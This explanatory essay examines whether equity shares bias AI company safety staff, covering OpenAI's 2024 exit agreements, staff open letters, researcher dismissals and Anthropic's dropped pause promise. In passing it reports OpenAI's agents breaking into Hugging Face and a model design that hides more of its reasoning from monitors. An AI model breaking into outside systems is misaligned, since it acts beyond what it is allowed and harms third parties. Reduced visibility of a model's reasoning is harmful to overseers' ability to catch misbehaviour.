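There is a good argument that equity should make staff more careful. A company that causes a disaster is likely to lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators, and its shares could become worthless. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit. Employees have more to lose than most investors. A pension fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic would lose little if the company collapsed, but Marta has nearly all her wealth there and can't sell most of it for months. If she believes that a launch could ruin the company, her shares give her a strong reason to object.

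Whether a delay is better for Marta financially depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a disaster would cut the share price by 80%, and a delay would remove the danger but cut the price by 10%. The delay would then lose her less money on average only if the chance of disaster were above 12.5% (10% divided by 80%). At a 2% chance, the launch would cost her $332,000 on average and the delay $2.1 million. Yet most people would want the company to wait at that level of risk if the disaster could kill thousands.

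The threshold depends on the assumptions. If Marta has no other wealth and each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally, the threshold drops to about 6.5%, because an 80% loss is much worse for her than eight losses of 10%. If a delay takes only 1% off the price, the threshold is 1.25%. If investors reward caution, as they may have done on 30 November, her shares give her a reason to wait at any level of risk. Ben would lose his whole gain in either a 10% or an 80% fall, so if he had to use his options soon, he would be better off financially with a launch, however likely the disaster was. This effect is weaker if his options last for years, since the price may recover after a delay.

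Timing weakens the argument further, because a delay lowers the share price now, whereas a disaster may be a year or more away. If Marta expects to sell 45% of her holding before anything could go wrong, a disaster would reduce the value of only the remaining 55%, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 23%. Requiring staff to hold their shares for longer would counter this, but it would also prolong their conflict of interest in cases where a warning would lower the price.

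Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they put into a company but don't have to pay for any further damage. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, its shares can't fall below zero, and other people bear the remaining $8.5 trillion. So if a delay costs 10% and Marta compares only her average financial losses, her threshold can't go below 10%, however bad the disaster.

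Much of the harm might also never reach the share price. A model might help a stranger commit a crime that nobody traces back to it, or slowly add to a problem that several companies share. If investigators trace only one disaster in four to the model responsible, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 50%. Lawsuits are supposed to make the company pay for such harm, and Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News. But a court would still need to establish what the model did.

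Human extinction is the extreme case. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes an AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cared only about its finances, it would take the gamble, because extinction is no worse for its owners' finances than bankruptcy. The share price can't correct this. Investors could never collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price reflects only futures in which someone is left to trade. Marta has overwhelming reasons to prevent extinction, since it would kill her and the people she loves, but she would have the same reasons without any shares.

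### How to tell whether shares bias staff

If shares bias safety staff, the effect should show up in several comparisons, most of which need records that only the companies have.

| What to compare | If shares bias staff | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the same test results by people with large and small holdings | Large holders see less danger | Ratings don't vary with holdings |
| The same person's ratings before and after a big sale | She reports more danger after selling | Nothing changes |
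| Staff and outside reviewers with no stake | Outsiders usually see more danger, above all where the evidence is ambiguous | Outsiders see more danger about as often as they see less |
| Dates of adverse findings | More findings come just after staff have had a chance to sell | Findings follow the testing schedule |
| Testers at companies with and without other large businesses | Testers whose employer depends on one model are more lenient | Leniency doesn't follow the employer's dependence on AI |

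A company could also test whether shares change what its testers believe or only what they are willing to say. It could ask them to rate a model's dangers twice, once anonymously and once under their names. If shares keep people quiet, the anonymous ratings will be higher, and the gap will be widest among those with the most unvested equity. If shares change what people believe, the two sets of ratings will match, and both will be lower than those of reviewers without a stake. A gap that is the same at every level of holdings would suggest that testers are afraid of their managers.

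Outsiders can see when some safety decisions were made, but timing alone proves little about why. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had a promise to pause when it was worth $4 billion, kept it at $183 billion and had dropped it at $380 billion, but the author declines to claim that the rising valuation caused the change. Models became more capable and competitors caught up over the same period, so the company might well have dropped the promise even if nobody there had owned shares.

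It is also hard to isolate the effect of shares by comparing large holders with small ones. The largest holders joined earliest, so they have more experience and are more likely to have come from the safety community. That background could lead them to rate risks higher than newcomers do, which could hide a real effect of their shares. If they rated risks lower, the reason might be that they know the models better.

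A fairer test would compare people who joined at nearly the same time. Anthropic's valuation almost doubled between September and November 2025. If the company set its grants in dollars, a tester who joined in September received nearly twice as many shares as one who joined in December on the same offer. The two would have similar experience and work on the same models, but a fall in the share price would cost the September recruit about twice as much. If September recruits consistently rated the same results as less dangerous, their shares would be the most likely reason. Anthropic could run this test without revealing what anyone owns.

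## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left the company to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Marta, the tester in the earlier example, loses money by giving a warning only if her company acts on it and the share price falls. But under OpenAI's terms, former staff risked losing money for the criticism itself, whether or not anyone acted on it.

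### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through a management company, which owned matching units in a second company, Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for both. A quarter of each grant vested after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Staff who left had 60 days to sign a "general release". If they didn't, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero, and they had to return any payouts they had received on them since leaving.

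A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Companies often ask for one when an employee leaves, so a new recruit who noticed the line had little reason to worry. But the Aestas agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI room to add other promises.

The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee included a non-disparagement clause. By signing, she agreed not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause also covered statements about the company's officers, directors, employees and investors. It had no end date and made no exception for true criticism.

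A second clause required her to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children. If any of them told somebody else, she would be in breach. A third clause covered confidential information, which OpenAI defined broadly enough to include its policies, staffing and practices.

All she received in return was the right to keep the units that had already vested. If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could recover those units and its legal costs. Any dispute would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, although either side could ask a court for an injunction.

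Suppose Marta had left a company with these terms, holding 150,000 vested options with a gain of $12.3 million. If she publicly calls for a delay that would lower the share price by 10%, and has a one in five chance of causing it, her expected loss through the share price is $249,000. A 2% chance that the company enforces the clause would cost her about as much. If nobody listens to her, the expected loss through the share price disappears, but the expected loss from the clause stays the same.

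The release was only one of several powers that OpenAI held over vested units:

| What triggered the power | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| Someone left and didn't sign a release within 60 days | Cancel all her units |
| Someone signed the release and broke it | Recover her units, plus legal costs if it won |
| OpenAI decided in good faith that a holder's membership would seriously harm its interests, or had cause to remove her | Remove her and cancel all her units, backdated to whatever she had done |
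| Someone left, for any reason | Buy out her units at any time for their "fair market value" |
| OpenAI held a tender offer | Decide who could sell, how much, when and at what price |

The third power was vaguer than the first two. A company might struggle to show that harm came from a critic's membership rather than her criticism, but the agreement let OpenAI decide. Under the fourth, a person could be bought out for a little or a lot, depending on who set the value. Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI's official fair market value for the units was $0, though buyers in tender offers were paying large sums for them.

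### Would the agreement have stood up in court?

A contributor to an online forum argued in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* that the exit agreement's demand for lifelong silence was completely unenforceable, with some caveats. Contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. When they joined, staff had agreed to sign a general release, not to stay silent for life. However, the writer had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

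OpenAI could have answered that staff had also accepted its right to approve the form of the release. But the Aestas agreement limited that right by barring OpenAI from using the release to reduce a former employee's rights concerning events after she left. Her lawyer could have argued that a ban on all future criticism reduced those rights.

Mowshowitz also spoke to someone who writes employment agreements of this kind, who thought that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause but objected to hiding one inside a release of claims. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer and one of four legal experts Vox consulted, told the site that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

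The threat could work even if no court ever settled the question. Someone with $3 million in units might think she had an 80% chance of winning in court and still decide that the freedom to criticize a former employer wasn't worth an expected loss of $600,000 plus legal fees.

### Seven days to sign

The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. When one departing employee asked for another week to review it, a representative replied that seven days was the limit. When another asked for two more weeks, a different representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was doing things by the book. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI always extended the deadline when somebody challenged it. Most people didn't challenge it, and a week is a short time to find a lawyer and make a decision involving millions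 of dollars.

One man declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, in which it replaced the threat to cancel his units with a warning that he would not be eligible for future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged.

Exclusion from tender offers may have been the more useful threat for OpenAI. Staff depended on these offers to turn their units into money, so a person whom the company excluded would still own her units but could collect only if OpenAI listed or paid out profits. OpenAI could also carry out this threat while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

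### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work). He refused to sign the release. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, the equity he gave up was 85% of his family's net worth. He later told the New York Times that it was worth about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, he expected his family to be left with about $300,000.

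Kokotajlo could discuss the terms of the exit agreement because he hadn't signed it. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the company had used these terms since at least 2019, and they became public only because Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox.

Piper's first report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), appeared on 17 May, the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI resigned. It described the lifelong ban on criticism, the ban on mentioning the agreement and the threat to vested equity. Piper gave these terms as the reason former staff had said so little about the departures.

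After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her contacts close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is probably too strong. Piper reported only that "most" former employees gave in, and OpenAI later referred to people who hadn't signed the departure papers. Someone who hadn't signed might still have kept quiet, for fear of losing their units or because the company had dropped the demand without publicity.

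One reader of Mowshowitz's post called former staff greedy for signing. Another replied that few people would pay millions of dollars for the right to be ruder about a former employer online, especially if they thought such terms were normal. That is a fair defence of most of those who signed, but a weaker one of safety staff, because what they knew about the company's actions could have mattered to everyone else.

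### What Altman and other executives knew

On 18 May, the day after the first report, Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about possibly cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

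Piper's second report, on 22 May, published some of the documents. Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of people, and Jason Kwon, then its general counsel, had signed the letter telling departing staff they needed to sign a release to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement three times, in different capacities.

His signatures are hard to reconcile with his claim not to have known about the threat to cancel equity, since the agreement stated it. He could have signed a long legal document without reading it, though the clause concerned the pay of everyone who left. The signatures are weaker evidence that he knew about the ban on criticism, because the Aestas agreement mentions only a general release, and the ban was in a separate paper with Lightcap's name on it.

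The other executives have less of an excuse. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February and began to update the papers in April. Yet Piper found the same kind of terms in a document from 29 April. By either account, the company kept asking people to sign after it knew about the problem, and it announced changes only after a journalist had written about the terms.

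In 2025, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that at an all-staff meeting Altman had denied knowing about the clause. According to Futurism, Markov concluded from Vox's documents that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees".

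The judge refused to accept the brief because its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions before her at that stage, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. She didn't rule on whether Markov was right.

### The release memo

In a memo to former employees on 23 May, seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses, and a spokesperson said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Some senior people probably had such agreements, because they had the bargaining power to ask for them.

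Press reports differed on how many people the memo freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the memo released "a majority" of past employees. Mowshowitz's readers noticed that nobody had confirmed every former employee received it. One suspected that OpenAI had not sent it to prominent safety researchers, who would still be unable to say so.

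The secrecy clause made this suspicion difficult to test. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee described being released from the ban on criticism, then realising that the duty to keep the ban secret might still apply. The employee said nothing publicly until the company's HR department gave permission. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, so their silence didn't show that they were still under the ban on criticism.

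The post's title refers to a trick that some internet companies have used. A company states on its website that it has never received a secret government order to hand over customer data. If it receives one, it isn't allowed to say so, but it can delete the statement, and attentive readers will infer that an order arrived. An AI employee could likewise publish a dated statement that she has signed no agreement she can't mention, and take it down if that changes. The method works best if people post the statement before they sign such an agreement, because it couldn't reveal much about someone who had already signed.

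Piper replied to the doubters that she was quite confident OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely, and that most people who received the email hadn't commented on it in public. She had spent weeks talking to former staff, so her judgement is better evidence than a count of public statements. Still, she couldn't list everyone who should have received the email, and was inferring that nobody had been left out.

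Mowshowitz thought the memo might not bind OpenAI, because former staff gave nothing in return and nobody had signed a new contract. But courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have reasonably relied on, and suing a critic after making this promise in writing would have been awkward for OpenAI.

The memo's omissions were more important. The memo lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to protect confidential information, and it didn't mention OpenAI's power to decide who could take part in tender offers. Mowshowitz advised former staff to sell all their equity at the next opportunity, since the company would have leverage over them as long as they owned any.

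### Changes to the tender rules

OpenAI's control over share sales became a separate dispute in June. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell "at the same price", wherever they now worked. A longer version of the statement, published by TechBullion, said this applied regardless of what they had signed when they left. But CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former staff could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. A current employee with $12 million in equity could therefore sell all but $2 million of it, while a former employee with the same amount had to keep $10 million.

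CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that one former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force former staff to sell their shares. He said that he and others needed answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation".

Within weeks, OpenAI changed the rules. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit. Best of AI's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, a summary of the same story, adds that the company gave up its right to force a sale at fair market value and would no longer exclude people who had gone to work for competitors. This last change seems to conflict with the earlier assurance that it made no difference where former employees worked,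 though perhaps OpenAI had the power to exclude them but had not used it.

When people want to sell more shares than the buyers will take, current staff still come first. Former employees who criticise the company have no lower priority than those who praise it.

In the first large sale under the new rules, in December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share. According to Fortune (2024), former staff could take part if they had received their stock more than two years earlier. OpenAI later changed its rules to let current and former employees donate shares to charity, which they had wanted for years (Field, *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*).

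As of December 2026, former staff who still hold equity depend much less on OpenAI's goodwill than they did in early 2024, but they will rely on the company to arrange sales until it goes public.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, a group of current and former staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. The signatories argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

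They asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money a person had already earned, as OpenAI's exit terms threatened to do. The second was an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and the third was a culture in which staff could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed.

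The letter contained few specific accusations. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Sherwood News suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might have kept them from saying more.

By then, OpenAI had promised not to enforce the ban on criticism, so that ban alone can't explain why its former staff gave so little detail. Their duty of confidentiality could explain it, and they would have had the same duty if the company had paid them entirely in cash. Kokotajlo was still bound by it even though he hadn't signed the release. The former staff may also have had nothing much worse to report, and been more worried about where the company was heading than about what it had already done.

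### Regulators, senators and the law

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. US rules bar companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law to the SEC, which pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to these rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

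The 2024 release supports the first allegation better than the second. It let former staff file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in investigations, but made them waive any money that might result. The consent requirement appears in the clause on confidential information, which barred any disclosure without written permission from the chief operating officer. A lawyer would probably read the exceptions for government agencies as overriding that clause, but an employee with a week to decide and no lawyer might not. OpenAI may also have used other versions of its agreements, and the complaint does not prove its allegations.

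Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman later that month about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked the company to show that its agreements didn't stop staff from going to regulators.

In 2025 Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. As introduced, it would bar companies from using contracts to make staff waive those protections. California passed its own law in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that closely matches the safety and risk staff discussed here. These employees may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company's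 activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it.

However, the California law would have done little about the main problem with OpenAI's exit terms. It covers reports to the authorities, which the 2024 release already allowed, but doesn't give staff a general right to criticise their employer in the press. Many of safety staff's worries, such as a rushed test or an overconfident report, also fall well short of a specific and substantial danger.

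### Buying silence and changing minds

The exit agreements are strong evidence that OpenAI used equity to keep departing employees silent. The documents set out the exchange plainly, and the emails show OpenAI's representatives reminding people what they might lose. The company apparently never cancelled anyone's units, but this matters little, because the threat could work without being carried out, and carrying it out would have risked exposing it.

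It is harder to tell how much criticism the agreements prevented. After OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism, a few former employees spoke up but most stayed quiet, which suggests that the ban was not the main thing holding them back. Some may have had no complaints. Others may have worried about confidentiality, their chances of selling their units, or how future employers would see them.

Companies also buy silence without equity, by offering cash severance, but someone who turns severance down is no worse off than before. OpenAI could threaten to take away most of what a person had earned over several years, because it controlled both the equity units and the only practical way to sell them. It couldn't have done this with salary it had already paid or with shares that employees could sell on a stock exchange.

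The case is much weaker evidence on whether equity changes how staff judge risks. The agreement applied when people left, after they had finished assessing OpenAI's models. Many current employees didn't know about the ban on criticism, so it couldn't have influenced their reports. If equity did sway them, it was through the ordinary hope that the company would do well, and the exit papers contain no evidence on that. Most of Kokotajlo's family's wealth depended on OpenAI when he concluded that the company couldn't be trusted, but he is one person, and he became known because he was unusual.

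## What staff who hold shares have said and done

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a decision by the company's board. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

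The people who signed had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and staff had few other ways to turn their profit participation units into cash. Suppose an engineer hoped to sell $2 million of units and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned, but only 30% if he didn't. His return would raise her expected proceeds by $1.2 million. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

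OpenAI later told California's attorney general that staff had supported Altman because of the company's mission. Former employees disputed this, pointing to financial incentives and distrust inside the company, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

Staff also had reasons to sign unrelated to the tender offer. The board never gave the public a full explanation, so many employees probably thought it was wrecking a successful company for no good reason. Anyone who held out could expect questions from colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter and said he regretted the harm to the company. Threatening to leave also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone.

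Safety researchers may have been less willing to sign. Someone checked the names at the time for the people who wrote an OpenAI paper on using one language model to explain the inner workings of another. Nine of them still worked there, and only five had signed. If every employee had a 10% chance of not signing, four or more people in a group of nine would not sign less than 1% of the time. The person may have picked this group because it looked unusual. But OpenAI gave these researchers the same kind of units as everyone else, so if they did sign less often, their opinions probably explain it better than their pay.

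### A request for every company to slow down

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted companies to develop the most advanced AI more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz reported on his blog, thezvi, that Wang later put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies.

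These people's call for a slowdown may have conflicted less with their financial interests than it first appears, because they asked for one across the industry. That may cost shareholders much less than a delay at one company. If Anthropic alone holds back a model, its customers can move to OpenAI or Google. If all three hold back, customers have nowhere better to go, each company keeps its place relative to the others, and all of them can spend less on computing power while they keep selling their current models.

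Suppose Marta, the Anthropic tester with 250,000 options in the earlier example, expects the share price to fall by 10% if Anthropic delays alone but by 3% if all the companies delay together. A joint delay would cost her about $620,000 instead of $2.1 million. She is one of more than a thousand signatories. If her signature has a one in ten thousand chance of bringing about the joint delay, signing costs her about $62 on average.

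The fall could be bigger than 3%, since investors have paid for very fast growth, which a long joint delay would postpone. Even so, one signature is so unlikely to change the outcome that shares give an employee little reason not to sign. Annoying a manager is probably a bigger worry, but signing became less likely to do that in September, when both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing.

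About 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that protected the value of their units, and perhaps a tenth of the industry's staff signed the later letter, which might have lowered the value of their shares. These rates are hard to compare because OpenAI's staff were reacting to a crisis at their own company, while the later letter went to people at several companies, many of whom don't work on AI models and may never have seen it.

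People also decline to sign letters because of the wording. In 2025 a commenter asked Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, why he had not signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global ban, but had doubts about requiring strong public support before it could be lifted. He said he might still sign.

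### Resigning before the equity vests

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first equity was due to vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told her he had nothing left to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation. If he had waited, he would have received his first shares in November, the month the company listed. The size of his grant is not public. If it was worth $4 million and vested over four years, the first six months would have brought him $500,000.

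Coxon's resignation is good evidence that a large sum doesn't always keep people in their jobs. It is weaker evidence that shares don't stop people from reporting dangers, because he wasn't reporting anything Anthropic had hidden. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he was worried about what competition would make companies do later. He also still held OpenAI shares, and if they were worth a lot, losing his Anthropic equity would have been easier to bear.

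At Stanford University in November, Coxon defended keeping his shares. When the political scientist Rob Reich suggested that giving them up would strengthen his case, Coxon agreed, called the shares "blood money" and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV. He has not disclosed how much he owns. He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

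His criticism of OpenAI could in theory have lowered the value of his holding, but one former employee's remarks are unlikely to move the valuation of a company worth over a trillion dollars. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in July 2026 that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his old colleagues to sell whatever they could. He told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until after the company listed. He thought a 50% fall was plausible, which would cost him $350,000. But his post, too, probably didn't make a fall more likely, so the advice cost him almost nothing.

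Mills notes that some researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably when their stock had already vested. They may have waited for the money, or their worries may have taken years to grow. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable AI, resigned without giving a reason. A day later, according to *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024), he wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, remains the clearest case of someone ready to lose vested equity to speak freely.

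### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who criticise a company from the inside can also lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third was Wang.

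All three had voiced alarm in public while they worked there, despite any shares they held. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. In another, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The dispute began with a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, so the three researchers wanted companies to preserve it. OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked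 them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, chats with the outside researcher on Signal, a messaging app, had been set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Balesni named the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. The table gives their accounts.

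| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for her old access to be removed, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately |

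Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a joint letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three fired researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

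OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that, according to the company's research leaders, an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their letter. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once, but it has not said publicly what they did. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which seems to conflict with the reason Wang says she was given.

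OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason for the dismissals. The design of a leading model is one of its most valuable secrets, and other companies guard theirs too. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects staff who share information with private safety groups. He withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

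Critics doubted the company's explanation. Koch and two co-authors (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. Mowshowitz pointed to the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter supporting Altman.

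Neither side has said publicly what became of the three researchers' equity. If OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise never to take back vested equity, they still own whatever had vested. They criticised the company publicly within days, which suggests that OpenAI has kept its promise to drop the ban on criticism.

They probably lost their unvested equity. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after leading a paper published in 2025, so if their grants vested over four years, most of their equity was still unvested. Colleagues who stay have to consider the same risk. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing her job added about $408,000 to Marta's expected cost of speaking up. If a tester in her position concluded from the dismissals that the chance was 10%, the added cost would be twice as much.

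Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand, and Korbak is in dispute with the company. Those colleagues may fear losing their salary or reputation more than their shares, though unvested equity can only add to the fear.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's leaders made the decision with the most money at stake. In February 2026, the month of its large staff share sale, the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause development. Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both officers were founders with very large shareholdings.

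The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive. Anthropic got a new valuation every two or three months between September 2025 and May 2026, so any date in that period was within about six weeks of one. The company's stated reason, the danger of pausing alone, doesn't depend on anyone's shares. Its leaders may also have decided it was more honest to drop a promise they no longer expected to keep. But shareholders would have wanted the same change, so the decision is also consistent with a financial motive.

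The change may have reduced the financial pressure on the testers themselves. Under the old promise, if the company kept its word, an adverse finding from Marta could have triggered a pause by itself, and the assumed 10% fall in the share price would have cost her $2.1 million. Now she has to persuade people, and if she has a one in five chance of success, her expected loss is $415,000. The leaders who make the final decision would lose hundreds of times as much as she would.

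### Carlsmith's reasons for taking the shares

Carlsmith's case is unusual because he explained his decision to join Anthropic before he had any vested shares to protect. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supports work on AI safety, to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. In the post announcing the move, he wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value.

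Adam Scholl, who argues that AI companies should pay risk evaluators without equity, asked in the comments why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity. He thought that anyone taking such a job should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they found further training or release unsafe. He would also have liked them to sell their shares in other AI companies, but thought this was less urgent because they have far more influence over their own employer's value.

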